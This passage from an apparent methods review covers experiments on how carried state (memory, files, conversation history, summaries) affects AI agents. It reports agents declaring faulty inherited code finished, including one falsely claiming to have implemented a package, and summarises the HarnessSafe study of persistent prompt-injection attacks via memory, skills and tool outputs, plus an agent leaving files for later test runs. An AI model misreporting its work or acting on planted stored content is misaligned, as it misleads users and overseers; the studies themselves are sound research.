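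In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on work left by a different agent. They collected 198 cases in which an agent had declared a task finished although hidden tests still failed. They then gave another agent the original request, either in the clean starting environment or in the one the first agent had left. The second agent could not see the earlier conversation and was not told that the work was faulty.

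All five models did worse with the inherited work. On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, GPT-6-Sol fell from 65.6% to 33.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash from 68.9% to 15.4%. Gemini-3.8-Flash scored highest from a clean start, at 72.2%, but dropped to third with the inherited work, at 20.0%. In the median case, the inherited code already passed 98.4% of the tests.

The agents could usually have fixed the faults in the work they inherited, since from a clean start they passed 73% to 88% of the tests that work failed. But in 59% to 88% of the failed runs that began from inherited work, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning. In one run, Gemini-3.8-Flash looked over the existing changes, ran the package's own tests and submitted without editing a file, reporting, "I have implemented the requested encryption package."

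Li and colleagues included only work that had failed, so their figures measure the harm from taking over faulty work that looks complete, not the average effect of taking over another agent's work. The effect could be positive when that work is sound.

### A reset in the middle of a job

Resetting the environment partway through a task can test whether accumulated state is hurting the agent. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *LongDS-Bench* with GPT-5.4 on long data analyses averaging 33 requests each. The agent wrote Python code in a session that kept its variables and intermediate results between requests. In the reset arm, the experimenters cleared the session once but left the conversation intact, so the agent could use it to rebuild what it needed. They then compared accuracy on the remaining requests with accuracy on the same requests in an uninterrupted run.

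Xu and colleagues sorted the analyses by how well the uninterrupted run had done on the same requests. The reset helped slightly where that run had scored low or in the middle, but hurt substantially where it had scored high. They interpret this as a trade-off, in which a reset clears away errors but also useful results.

Regression to the mean could produce much of the same pattern. Suppose the reset had no effect on an analysis in which the agent averages 50%. If the uninterrupted run happened to score 25%, the run with the reset would still score 50% on average, so the reset would appear to add 25 points. If the uninterrupted run scored 75%, the reset would appear to cause a loss of 25 points. Xu and colleagues used the uninterrupted run's score both to form the groups and to calculate the gain. They also used that run's overall accuracy to choose when to reset. Using one uninterrupted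 run to form the groups and a second to calculate the gain would solve the problem. Without that second run, the experiment is weak evidence that a reset helps failing runs.

### Faster starts with carried experience

Keeping state between tasks can also help. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave agents sequences of three to five related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. In the persistent arm, the agent kept its conversation, code and experimental results. In the reset arm, it started each problem in a new session with an empty workspace. The first problem in each sequence did not count toward the comparison, because the agent had no earlier experience in either arm.

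To measure how quickly an agent found good solutions, Qin and colleagues averaged its best score so far over the whole time limit B:

U = (1/B) ∫₀ᴮ best(t) dt

Here best(t) is the hidden-test score, from 0 to 1, of the best solution the agent had submitted by time t. Two agents with the same final score get different values of U if one reached that score sooner.

Persistence raised U for all five agents. On a 100-point scale, Kimi K3 gained 21.3 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 20.9. The other gains were much smaller: GPT-5.4 improved by 3.0 points, GPT-5.6-Sol by 6.1 and Claude Opus 5 by 7.5. But only Sonnet 4.6 ended with clearly better solutions than in the reset arm, by 7.6 points, while the other four finished within a point of their reset results. Averaged over the agents, the persistent arm's lead in best score fell from 24.0 points after a quarter of the time to 1.2 at the deadline.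 An evaluator with a short time limit would therefore conclude that experience helps a great deal, even though it might have almost no benefit under a longer limit.

The smaller gains in speed are uncertain because most comparisons used one run per arm. When Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison three times for GPT-5.6-Sol, the gain in U varied by up to 7.1 points, more than that model's average gain. Averaging over nine families of problems reduces this noise but does not remove it.

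They also measured how much each agent improved on the score of its first valid solution. By this measure, the advantage of persistence disappeared for every agent, which suggests that experience mainly helped them get started. However, the first solution partly depends on the carried state. The measure therefore compares agents that start from different points and doesn't isolate how well they search afterward.

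A smaller experiment started every session fresh but restored one channel between problems by giving some agents cards with lessons an agent had written while working on earlier problems. Other agents received cards from an unrelated sequence, as a placebo, or no cards. Compared with the unrelated cards, the relevant ones gave Opus 5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6-Sol a better first solution but slowed their search overall. They gave Sonnet 4.6 a worse first solution but sped up its search. The written lessons evidently do not account for the whole effect of a persistent session, though this test covered only one sequence of problems.

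### From a difference to a cause

If a full reset changes an agent's behavior by more than chance would explain, something carried over from earlier tasks affected it, but the result does not show what. Froger and colleagues list damage to the environment, information lost in summaries, outdated beliefs and reduced effort as possible causes of the gap they observed, and state that their experiment does not distinguish between these causes.

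State carried over between tasks may matter even if resetting the environment doesn't change the average result, because helpful and harmful effects can cancel out. An agent familiar with the code saves time but may also skip a check. GPT-5.4's average score on SWE-Bench Pro hardly changed, but the number of issues it solved only some of the time grew by almost half.

Clearing the channels one after another, such as the conversation, then the notes, then the files, can help narrow down the cause. With n channels this takes n + 1 arms, far fewer than the 2ⁿ needed to test every combination. But if the channels interact, the results depend on the order. In the two-fault version of the refund case, clearing the history lowers the rate of wrong refunds by 36 points if it comes first, but by only 6 if it comes after repairing the records. Clearing a single channel and leaving the rest in place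 avoids choosing an order, although the result still depends on the state of the other channels.

### State that a reset does not reach

All these comparisons assume that the reset worked. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), a checklist for benchmark designers, includes clearing all old data and state before each new task. Clearing everything is difficult when an action takes effect after the run ends.

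Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, used a small simulated service to show that one run can alter the score of the next. They replayed fixed tool calls without a model, so the agent's behavior could not vary. The first run asked the service to change a value, which it did after a delay of up to a quarter of a second. The second run started with fresh task files but used the same service. The late change from the first run altered the second run's score in 150 of 200 pairs, which were all the pairs with a delay. This happened in none of 200 pairs when they waited for the change to finish, restored the value and checked it before starting the second run. It also never happened when each run stored its values under a separate name.

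The 150 cases show how the failure works, but not how common it is, because the experimenters chose the delays. Published benchmarks often don't give enough information to determine how common it is. Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed the public documentation of ten benchmarks. Eight clearly described either a reset or state that was kept on purpose. Six did not explain what happened to operations still running at the end, and only three gave clear evidence that their runs were separate. A single reviewer classified the documentation, and the benchmarks may have safeguards that it omits.

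Real services are harder to reset than simulated ones. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (Beechey, Yuen et al., 2026) trains agents on Android phones hosted in the cloud. A full reset takes several minutes, so between tasks the system only returns the phone to the home screen, and changes to files or the clipboard can remain. The system occasionally resets the phones fully, but even a full reset does not remove a social media post. It can also ask the agent to clean up after itself. In an experiment on state carried between tasks, the quality of the reset would then depend on the agent under test, and an agent that worked carelessly might also clean up carelessly.

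Material from one test can also carry over to another during safety evaluations. Casheekar and Tangirala cite a report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, about an agent that left instructions and files behind during a cybersecurity test. Agents in later runs found and used them.

If state left over from the persistent arm reaches the reset arm, the two arms become more alike and the measured effect of carried state will usually be too small. An evaluator could then conclude that an agent's past does not matter, when in fact the reset failed to remove it. Using separate accounts for each run prevents some of this contamination, as does checking the restored state just before the next run begins. Neither can undo a public post or an email that someone has already read, so experiments that need a true reset have to use simulated posting and email services.

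## Removing or replacing stored memory and files

A reset clears whole groups of channels at once. To test a single note, file or skill (a saved set of instructions that the agent loads for a particular kind of task), the experimenter has to remove or replace that item and leave everything else as it was. The steps of such a selective state ablation are:

1. Pause the run shortly before the behavior of interest and save a snapshot, a copy of the conversation, memory store, files and environment from which the run can resume.
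2. Make a separate copy of the snapshot for every run in every arm.
3. In the treated copies, delete or replace the one item.
4. Decide whether the agent may write to its memory and files after the run resumes, and apply the same rule in every arm.
5. Resume each copy with the same request, and compare how often the behavior occurs.
6. Check the logs of the unaltered arm to see whether the item reached the model's prompt or, for a script, whether the agent ran it.

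The last step helps explain a null result, since an agent may store a note and never look it up. Even when the agent retrieves a memory, the model may not use it properly. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), 61% to 62% of the errors across three memory systems came after the system had retrieved the memory it needed.

### What to put in its place

The result depends on what the experimenter compares the original entry with.

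| Comparison arm | What the difference from the original measures |
|---|---|
| Empty memory store | The effect of everything in memory, including the useful entries |
| Entry deleted | The effect of the entry, plus that of whatever the agent retrieves instead |
| Irrelevant entry of equal length | The effect of the entry's content, with the length of the prompt held constant |
| Corrected entry | The effect of the wrong detail compared with the right one |
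| Original entry, deleted and saved again | Side effects of the editing, such as a new timestamp |

A placebo arm goes through the same handling as the treated arm but leaves out the change under test. If it differs from the untouched run by more than chance would explain, the editing procedure itself is affecting the agent.

Suppose the shop in the refund case tests the note that gives the return limit as 60 days, and finds that the agent pays 40% of the refunds it should refuse when it has the original note, 15% when it has an irrelevant note and 5% when it has a corrected one. Correcting the note lowers the rate by 35 percentage points. Removing the wrong figure accounts for 25 of those points, and supplying the right one accounts for the other 10. If the shop only plans to delete the note, it should expect an improvement closer to 25 points.

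An irrelevant entry works as a control only if it reaches the prompt. Many memory systems retrieve entries that resemble the request, so they would skip an irrelevant one, such as a note about parking. The experimenter then has to insert the note where the original entry would have appeared.

### Testing one memory at a time

Srivastava (2026), in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used this kind of experiment to choose which memories a model should see. The method, Causal Memory Intervention, has the model answer a question with no memory, with one candidate memory, and with an altered version of that memory. It then calculates two differences:

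Utility = score with the memory − score with no memory

Stability = score with the memory − score with the altered memory

The test set had 87 questions about long conversations, with 89 useful memories, 348 irrelevant ones and 54 harmful ones written to mislead. GPT-4.1 answered the questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average utility was +0.307 for useful memories, −0.009 for irrelevant ones and −0.033 for harmful ones.

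The small figure for harmful memories may understate the damage false memories can do. GPT-4.1 answered only 3.4% of the questions successfully without any memory, so there were few good answers that a false memory could make worse. Adding the false entry to a store that also contains the correct one would be a better test of harm.

Altering a useful memory lowered the score by only 0.027 on average, compared with 0.307 for removing it, so the alterations mostly preserved what the model relied on. The selection rule keeps a memory if its utility is above zero and its stability is at least zero, which Srivastava describes as a check that the benefit survives the alteration. But a memory whose benefit disappears when altered also passes, because the formula gives it a high stability.

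When used to select memories, the method scored 0.846, barely above the 0.839 of an ordinary similarity search. It let through none of the 54 harmful memories, while the search let through 53, but it used the benchmark's own labels to screen them out. It also needed the correct answer to score each candidate, so it cannot be used live in this form, though someone investigating a known failure usually knows what the agent should have done.

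### Two routes for one error

An agent's mistake can persist both in its memory and in the conversation, where it shapes what the user asks next. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these two routes. They wrote 144 conversations of 15 turns and, at the third turn, replaced the model's answer with either a correct one or a version with one false statement. The program that updates the memory and the program that simulates the user each received one of the two versions, which gave four combinations. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo3-7B, answered the questions.

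In ordinary conversation, the error raised the share of Qwen's answers containing the falsehood by 58 percentage points after one turn, but by only 4 after twelve. The error often remained in memory after that, and a direct question could still elicit the falsehood. An ablation that measures only ordinary behavior can therefore miss a memory entry's effect because the later conversation doesn't involve that entry.

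In a second experiment, with Qwen2.5-7B only, Xiao and colleagues let both routes carry the error, then repaired one or both before the third turn after the error. They asked direct questions about the fact and measured how much more often the model gave the false answer than in a run that never had the error.

| Repair | Remaining effect | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 points | – |
| Conversation | 12.9 points | 27.5% |
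| Memory | 5.3 points | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.3 points | 98.3% |

The two separate repairs remove 4.9 and 12.5 points, a total of 17.4, while the joint repair removes 17.5. The routes therefore hardly interacted here, unlike the history and records in the refund case. In the main experiment, the interactions were mostly negative or near zero. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to overlap, since a second route adds little once the first has produced the error.

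The 70.2% applies to errors that entered memory, because Xiao and colleagues kept only the conversations in which the false statement was stored. The figure also depends on the memory system. The error gradually disappeared in a system that rewrites its summary after every turn, but it stayed in one that keeps separate entries.

### Harmful content in different parts of a harness

*HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that persist in an agent's stored state. Its benchmark has 328 cases across seven kinds of channel, called carriers. In each case, content that an attacker has influenced enters the system, persists in one of the channels, and may cause harm when a user later makes an innocent request. A containment score records how early the agent or harness stopped the attack, from 100 if the agent never encountered the harmful content to 0 if the whole attack succeeded.

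| Containment score | GPT-5.6-Sol in Codex CLI | GPT-5.6-Sol in Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (72 cases) | 60.0 | 39.3 | 45.2 | 48.4 |
| Skills (84) | 47.0 | 37.2 | 70.0 | 35.2 |
| Tool descriptions and results (70) | 64.3 | 42.5 | 60.6 | 53.9 |
| Memory turned into a skill (36) | 88.2 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 31.8 |
| Subagent output (30) | 46.7 | 40.0 | 57.8 | 25.0 |
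| Session summary (30) | 84.3 | 40.0 | 56.0 | 33.0 |
| Shared files (6) | 93.3 | 10.0 | 40.0 | 10.0 |
| All channels | 62.3 | 39.4 | 58.7 | 40.1 |
| **Attack success rate** | 4.0% | 16.9% | 1.3% | 24.7% |

GPT-5.6-Sol did much better in Codex CLI than in Claude Code, so neither the model nor the harness alone determines the result. The scores can't be used to tell which channel is most dangerous, because each channel was tested with its own set of attacks, and those written for skills may be harder to resist than those written for memory.

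The benchmark's removal experiment gives stronger causal evidence. Zhang and colleagues ran 279 of the cases with Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code under five conditions:

- **Full attack.** 72 attacks succeeded (25.8%).
- **Harmless source.** A harmless version replaced the attacker's content from the start. One attack counted as successful (0.4%).
- **Persistence blocked.** The agent encountered the content, but the experimenters blocked or removed the stored state before the later request. Seven succeeded (2.5%).
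- **Late removal.** The content stayed in storage until just before the later request. Five succeeded (1.8%).
- **Unrelated request.** The stored content stayed, but the user asked for something else. None succeeded.

The fall from 72 successes to five is far too large to be chance, so most of these attacks depended on the stored item. Deleting the item just before use worked about as well as never letting it persist. An operator who finds such an item in time can therefore prevent most of the harm, at least in cases like these, where the experimenters knew exactly what to delete. The few attacks that still succeeded may have used another route, but we cannot tell from the counts alone.

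### Ten games per arm

Most ablations have fewer runs and smaller effects. In *AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro played Slay the Spire 2, a card game that takes hundreds of decisions. The harness built a new prompt for each decision from separate layers, including summaries of past games and a library of strategic skills. The experimenters switched the layers on and off, and froze the summaries and the skill library so that nothing the agent did in one game could affect the next.

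| Arm | Wins in 10 games |
|---|---|
| Basic prompt, no memory or skills | 3 |
| Full prompt, no memory or skills | 4 |
| Full prompt and hand-written skills | 6 |
| Full prompt and template-based skills | 6 |
| Full prompt, hand-written skills and past games | 6 |

In the main comparison, one arm won 3 times and the other 6, but a difference at least this large would occur about 37% of the time if the two arms were equally good (p ≈ 0.37 on Fisher's exact test). The 95% intervals for the win rates are 11% to 60% for the arm with 3 wins and 31% to 83% for the arm with 6. Cheng and colleagues accordingly call the result directional and do not claim significance.

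These two arms also differ in their prompts. The comparison that changes only the skills has 4 wins against 6 (p ≈ 0.66 by the same test).

Small samples are just as weak as evidence of no effect. Ten games per arm are too few to show that the summaries of past games are useless at this difficulty, even though adding them left the number of wins at 6. On a 100-point game score, the 95% interval for their effect runs from a loss of 21.7 points to a gain of 14.9, which rules out only very large effects.

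The value of a stored item also depends on which model reads it. With the skills and summaries produced from Gemini's games, Qwen 3.6 27B's average score rose from 14.6 to 26.9, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 41.3 to 33.8. These changes are also uncertain because each arm had only five games.

### Several copies of the same fact

Even a large experiment can miss a cause if the same information is stored in two places. Suppose the shop's agent has the 60-day limit in both its note and its script, and that its rate of wrong refunds is 60% with both or either one, and 4% with neither. An experimenter who removes only one item at a time would see no change and conclude that neither matters, even though removing both lowers the rate by 56 percentage points.

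Removing the items together reveals their effect, and the experimenter can then restore them one at a time. If the rate returns to 60% with only the note restored, the note alone is enough to produce the effect. Causal Memory Intervention has the same advantage because it tests each memory without the others.

Copies of the same information may not look alike. In *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a memory system produced 967 entries of its own from 2,795 conversation turns, and later entries drew on earlier ones. Deleting the original message leaves such copies in place. Cached outputs and skills can also remain after their source is deleted (*MEMOREPAIR*, 2026).

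Sometimes no single remaining entry states the fact, but several together imply it. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, built 456 fictional secrets of this kind into long conversations. An assistant might be able to work out who owns a firm from a contract, a filing and a dinner booking. A sufficient set is a smallest combination of messages that implies the secret, and each secret has about 16 of them. If D is the set of messages that state the secret outright, deleting the set X removes the secret only if:

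D ⊆ X, and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every sufficient set S

The deletion must include every explicit statement and at least one message from each sufficient set. On average, deleting three well-chosen messages in addition to the explicit statements is enough, so joint removal does not have to empty the store.

When the experimenters deleted only the explicit statements, four models (MiMo-V2.5, GLM-5.3-Flash, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) still recovered 85% to 99% of the secrets when given all the surviving evidence. They recovered far fewer when they relied on the memory system's own search, for example 57% to 60% in one system that stores every message separately. An agent's failure to produce a fact therefore does not show that the fact is gone. In a check with Qwen3.8-Flash, deleting both the statements and all the related evidence reduced recovery to 0%.

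The same test is useful in an ablation. Before concluding that a deleted entry had no effect, the experimenter can give all the remaining related material directly to the model and ask for the fact the entry recorded. If the model still answers correctly, the deletion was incomplete and the result is uninformative.

Finding the related material is the hard part. In *MemCut*, a search found 20 messages and a model chose ten more to delete from among them, but 39% to 76% of the secrets were still recoverable. Letting the model choose ten from 60 messages instead lowered recovery by 12.5 to 23.9 percentage points, while deleting all of the original 20 lowered it by at most 6.5. Looking for contradictions in the store does not solve the problem, because the copies may agree. In *MemDoctor* (2026), when every record contained the same wrong value, a model without outside feedback found nothing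 wrong in two thirds of cases.

### When the agent restores what was deleted

An agent can also undo an ablation by finding the deleted information again. In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026) measured this in two coding agents that used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They deleted old content from the agents' working history but left the files it came from. In one arm, they removed every tool output two turns after it arrived. One of the agents, Trae, still solved 70 of 100 tasks, close to its usual average of 74.6. But its median run was 73% longer, and the share of its file reads that repeated earlier ones was 4.6 times as high.

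In other arms, the outputs to delete were chosen at random. The agents fetched the deleted outputs again 1.5 to 5 times as often as the ones they still had, so the deletion caused the extra fetching. An experimenter who looked only at the number of solved tasks would have concluded that the agents hardly needed their old tool outputs. When Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues deleted each output before Trae could see it, the agent solved no tasks.

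The agent may write a deleted entry back to its memory store. Suppose the shop deletes the incorrect note, but an outdated help page still gives the limit as 60 days. The agent reads the page while helping one customer, saves a new note and relies on it for the rest of the day. The experimenter can prevent this by blocking all writes to the store, or only those that restate the deleted claim. Blocking all writes also stops the agent from saving useful notes, so the arm that keeps the original note needs the same block.

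The shop could then run four arms and count wrong refunds over the following day. These figures are again invented:

| Wrong refunds | Writes allowed | Writes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Note kept | 40% | 40% |
| Note deleted | 35% | 15% |

When the agent can write to memory, deleting the note lowers the wrong-refund rate by only 5 percentage points, which is the improvement the shop would see if it changed nothing else. When writes are blocked, deleting the note lowers the rate by 25 points, because the note stays out of memory all day. The agent undoes the other 20 points of improvement by writing the note again, so the shop can get them only if it also corrects the help page or controls what the agent saves.

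## Editing the conversation history the agent sees

The model reads the conversation on every call, so its own earlier messages are an obvious possible cause when an agent goes wrong. To test them, the experimenter restores a run to a chosen point, changes the text in the model's prompt, leaves the files and records alone, and lets the agent continue. The difference between this continuation and an unedited one is a controlled direct effect of the history. A repaired conversation may no longer match the files and records, as in the two-fault refund experiment.

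Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish four kinds of edit. The table shows each one applied to the headphone refund. In that example, the agent had told another customer on its first day that the shop accepts returns for 60 days.

| Edit | In the refund case | Explanation it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the errors | Change "60 days" to "30 days" in the old message | The agent errs because its history contains an error | Whether losing the wrong figure or gaining the right one made the difference |
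| Change the speaker | Keep the sentence word for word, but attribute it to a colleague | The agent checks a statement more or less carefully depending on who seems to have made it | Whether the agent would act differently without the statement |
| Substitute a history of equal length | Replace the old exchange with one about parcel tracking | A long history harms the agent whatever it contains | Which part of the original content mattered, if the behavior changes |
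| Insert an error or a summary | Add the wrong message to a clean conversation | Such an error is enough to produce the behavior | Whether it produced the behavior in the original run |

Repair and insertion can lead to different conclusions about the same message. If the script also contains the 60-day limit, repairing the message will not stop the wrong refunds, but inserting it into a clean run might start them. An inserted error may also be more obvious than the errors agents make themselves, and so have a larger effect.

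### Repaired errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues used the first and fourth kinds of edit together. The model had to keep a running sum over many turns. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, Sinha's team gave the model histories with a controlled share of wrong answers and tested its accuracy at turn 100. A history without errors serves as the repaired one. Because the model is always tested at turn 100, the number of turns cannot explain a difference in accuracy between these histories.

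All the errors in this experiment appeared as the model's own answers, so it cannot show whether the same errors would matter less if they came from someone else. The task, adding numbers, also does no damage outside the conversation. An agent that acts on a wrong figure may change a database, and repairing the conversation then removes only part of the harm, as in Xiao and colleagues' experiment, where the memory store still held the falsehood.

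### One changed answer, with the user's messages replayed

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, looked for the individual answers that make a conversation go wrong. A simulated user revealed a task, such as a math problem or a request for code, piece by piece. GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B all did worse this way than when they received the whole task at once.

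A method called Turn Surgery replaces one of the model's intermediate answers with the word "Acknowledged". The experimenters then resend the user's recorded messages, have the model regenerate all its later answers, and score the last one. They did this for each intermediate answer in 237 conversations that had gone worse than the one-message version, which gave 1,440 usable results. Averaged over the conversations, 31.5% of the edits improved the final score, 57.6% left it unchanged and 10.8% lowered it. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one edit helped.

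The last figure overstates how often a single answer caused a conversation to go badly. The experimenters had chosen conversations that went badly, so some would have gone better on a second attempt even without an edit, and each conversation had about six attempts. The models were inconsistent even at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimize randomness. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 of the edits with the largest effects, only 43 gave the same kind of result in all three runs.

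An unedited replay deals with this problem by keeping the original answer and regenerating everything after it, so both arms get a second attempt. In 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, the edits raised the score by 0.085 more than unedited replay did, on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% interval 0.027 to 0.154). Of 219 edits, 57 did better than the unedited replay and 35 did worse. Earlier answers therefore affect later ones, but many apparent rescues in the main experiment may have been luck.

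Replacing all the intermediate answers at once produced an average gain of 0.027 over 2,973 conversations, but DeepSeek V3.2 lost 0.149. There was a gain of 0.223 on tasks that required function calls and a loss of 0.133 on programming tasks, perhaps because an earlier draft of the code is useful even when it has faults. A harness that routinely deleted the model's old answers would therefore help on some tasks and hurt on others.

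The main limitation of Turn Surgery is that a real user would have replied differently to the edited messages. For example, if the model originally asked which year the user meant, and the user answered "2019", the edit replaces the question with "Acknowledged" but keeps the answer. The simulated user in these conversations chose and worded each message in response to what the model had just written. Replaying those messages therefore measures how the model's old text affects the model directly, but leaves out any effect that passes through the user.

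This omission can bias the estimate in either direction. The replay overstates the benefit of preventing a mistake if the user would have noticed and corrected it, and understates the benefit if the user would have believed it and built further requests on it. The experimenter can instead have a simulated user write new replies in both arms, but the result then depends on how well the simulation imitates people, and the two conversations may soon be about different things. The problem is smaller for an agent that works mainly through tools, because the tools can respond to the new actions.

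### The same words from a different speaker

A chat model's prompt labels each message with a role, such as user, assistant or tool. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models overlook their own mistakes because of this label. The experimenters inserted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and kept the problems where the model continued without correcting it. In one arm, they then asked the model to audit its work. In the others, they first repeated the false step, character for character, as a user message, a calculator result or an entry in a block labeled as memory.

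The test covered nine models in 12 combinations of model and subject, usually with 30 problems each. In 10 combinations, at least one of the new labels significantly raised the rate at which the model named and rejected the error. The significant increases ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. With Llama-3.3-70B on math problems, the rate rose from 0% to 86.7% when the false step appeared as a memory. With Claude Sonnet 4, it rose from 53.3% to 93.3%.

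Chen and colleagues copied the claim and left the original in place, so repetition alone might have drawn the model's attention to it. To check, they repeated the claim at the same point inside the model's own reasoning. For Qwen2.5-72B on math, this raised the correction rate from 16.7% to only 23.3%, while the memory version raised it to 70.0%. Repetition and position therefore explain little of the memory version's increase.

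Further variants make it less clear that the change of speaker caused the effect. Putting the copied claim in plain brackets, with no new role, gave 33.3%, and putting it in a system message under a nonsense label gave 30.0%. The word "memory" in the label therefore contributed more than the change of role, at least for this model. The word "retrieved" worked almost as well, at 63.3%. An experimenter who changes the speaker should include a meaningless label as a placebo, because a new label also separates the claim from the surrounding text and can suggest where it came from.

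Final answers did not improve significantly despite the higher correction rates. Qwen2.5-72B already reached the right answer in 76.7% of the audited problems, mostly without mentioning the false step, and in 80.0% with the memory version. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 70.0% to 56.7%, a drop that chance could explain. The edit changes whether the model reports an error, which matters for monitoring an agent, but the experiment gives no reason to expect the agent to perform better.

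The effect may also be smaller in newer models. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and gpt-oss-20B, which reasons at length before answering, showed no significant gain. In a separate check with 57 trials, DeepSeek-R1 named the error every time under every label.

### Seventy-eight rounds of invented cooperation

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) used a substituted history to find out why models cooperate less when they can see more of the past. In the paper's Trust Game, two copies of a model choose in each round whether to cooperate. Each earns 10 points if both cooperate and 4 if neither does, but a player who defects against a cooperator earns 20. When Llama-3.3-70B could see the last 80 rounds, it cooperated only 6.9% of the time.

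The experimenters then replaced the oldest 78 of the 80 rounds with invented ones in which both players cooperated. Llama-3.3-70B now cooperated 97.4% of the time, with the same number of rounds in its prompt. Replacing only the two oldest rounds had almost no effect, and the model cooperated 9.0% of the time.

However, the invented rounds are not neutral, because the edit adds a record of trust as well as removing a record of defection. Another part of the study, in which the models saw only the last two rounds, helps to separate these effects.

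| Cooperation in the Trust Game | 80 real rounds | Only 2 real rounds | 2 real and 78 invented rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9% | 52.1% | 97.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2.2% | 45.2% | 87.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5% | 51.2% | 84.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8% | 37.8% | 45.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 28.7% | 36.3% |

For Llama-3.3-70B, hiding the older rounds raises cooperation by about 45 points, and adding the false record raises it by another 45, so about half of the improvement would come from removing the bad history. For GPT-OSS-20B, most of the improvement comes from that removal. This split is rough because the prompt in the middle column is also much shorter. A history of equal length from an unrelated game would be a better placebo.

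A second version of the experiment gives stronger evidence that length is not the explanation. It used the Traveler's Dilemma, in which players gain by undercutting each other's claims. One invented history was fully cooperative, and another of the same length mixed cooperation with defection in proportions based on the real games. With two real rounds left in place, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8% of the time after the first history and 3.1% after the second. Mistral-7B went from 52.4% to 28.8%. But Gemma-3-12B cooperated at least 94% of the time with either invented history, compared with 35.3% with its real one. The presence of defections therefore cannot fully explain Gemma's results, and their order or the cleaner pattern of the invented rounds may also matter.

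These figures come from games of up to 500 rounds in which Liu and colleagues gave both players the invented record every round, so each cooperative move became part of what the other player saw next. Showing one agent an altered history once could have a much smaller effect.

The effect of history also depends on whether the model reasons before answering. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time when it was given 80 real rounds but told to answer without reasoning first. A report of this effect therefore needs to include which model was tested and whether it wrote out its reasoning.

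### Before and after a compaction

Harnesses routinely replace histories with summaries, so compaction is the most practical case of the fourth kind of edit. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, using AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that agents operate through code. MiniMax-M3 served as the agent and also wrote the summaries. At each of 590 compactions, the experimenters rebuilt the state of the apps and continued the run from two versions of the history. One was the text the agent had just before the compaction. The other was the new summary followed by the most recent turn. They ran the agent three to five times from each version, for at most five actions each time.

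On the first action after the summary, the agent made about 11 more failed or blocked calls per 100 runs than it did with the earlier text. It also repeated old calls more often, mainly from the second action onward. Pakhomov and Nijkamp reran the released analysis, which counts failed and repeated actions together, and found that the summary added 0.13 such actions per run after one step and 0.51 after five.

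For every compaction after the first, the earlier text already began with a summary, so the experiment measures the effect of one more compaction. Five actions are too few to show whether the task fails. The experiment also assumes that the rebuilt apps were in the same state in both arms, which Min and colleagues did not measure.

A follow-up, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, ran the agent to the end of the task, nine times from each version, with no further compaction. The study's agents were GPT-5.6 Luna and MiniMax-M3. It defines the harm done by a compaction at step t as:

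Hₜ = success rate from the earlier text − success rate from the summary

Of 197 compactions, 151 made the rest of the run longer, but only 12 added more than five steps. Only 11 compactions lowered the success rate by more than 50 percentage points. Chance would produce only about three drops of that size even if every task had a 50% success rate, so most of the 11 are probably real.

In the 15 failed runs, 43 of 67 compactions left the success rate unchanged, 20 lowered it and four raised it. Another 27 compactions lowered it in runs that succeeded. Blaming each failure on the last compaction before it would usually be wrong, and would miss the harmful compactions from which the agent recovered.

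The harms also add up exactly to the overall cost of compaction:

success rate without compaction − success rate with it = E[ Σₜ Hₜ ]

The sum covers all the compactions in a run, and E is the average over runs. The formula follows from tracking the agent's chance of success if no further compaction occurred. Between compactions, that chance rises and falls with luck, but these changes average out to zero. At each compaction it falls by Hₜ, so these falls account for the whole gap. The double counting in the refund case cannot happen here, because each harm is measured with the earlier compactions in place and no later ones. The harm assigned to one summary may therefore depend on the summaries before it.

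A cheaper test samples only the agent's next action and doesn't carry it out. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Skill Evolution*, do this to decide whether a change to the context would improve a particular decision. In the first compaction study, the experimenters sampled 24 next actions from each version of the history and measured how far the choices differed from those made with the full history:

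d(p, q) = ½ Σₐ |p(a) − q(a)|

Here p(a) and q(a) are the probabilities of action a under the two histories. The distance is 0 if the probabilities are the same under both histories and 1 if no action can occur under both. After a correction for sampling noise, the distance was 0.149 when the agent had the previous summary and the recent events in full, 0.233 when it had the new summary, and 0.289 when the recent events were missing. Compared with leaving the recent events out, keeping them in full reduced the distance by 0.140 and summarizing them reduced it by 0.056, or 40% as much.

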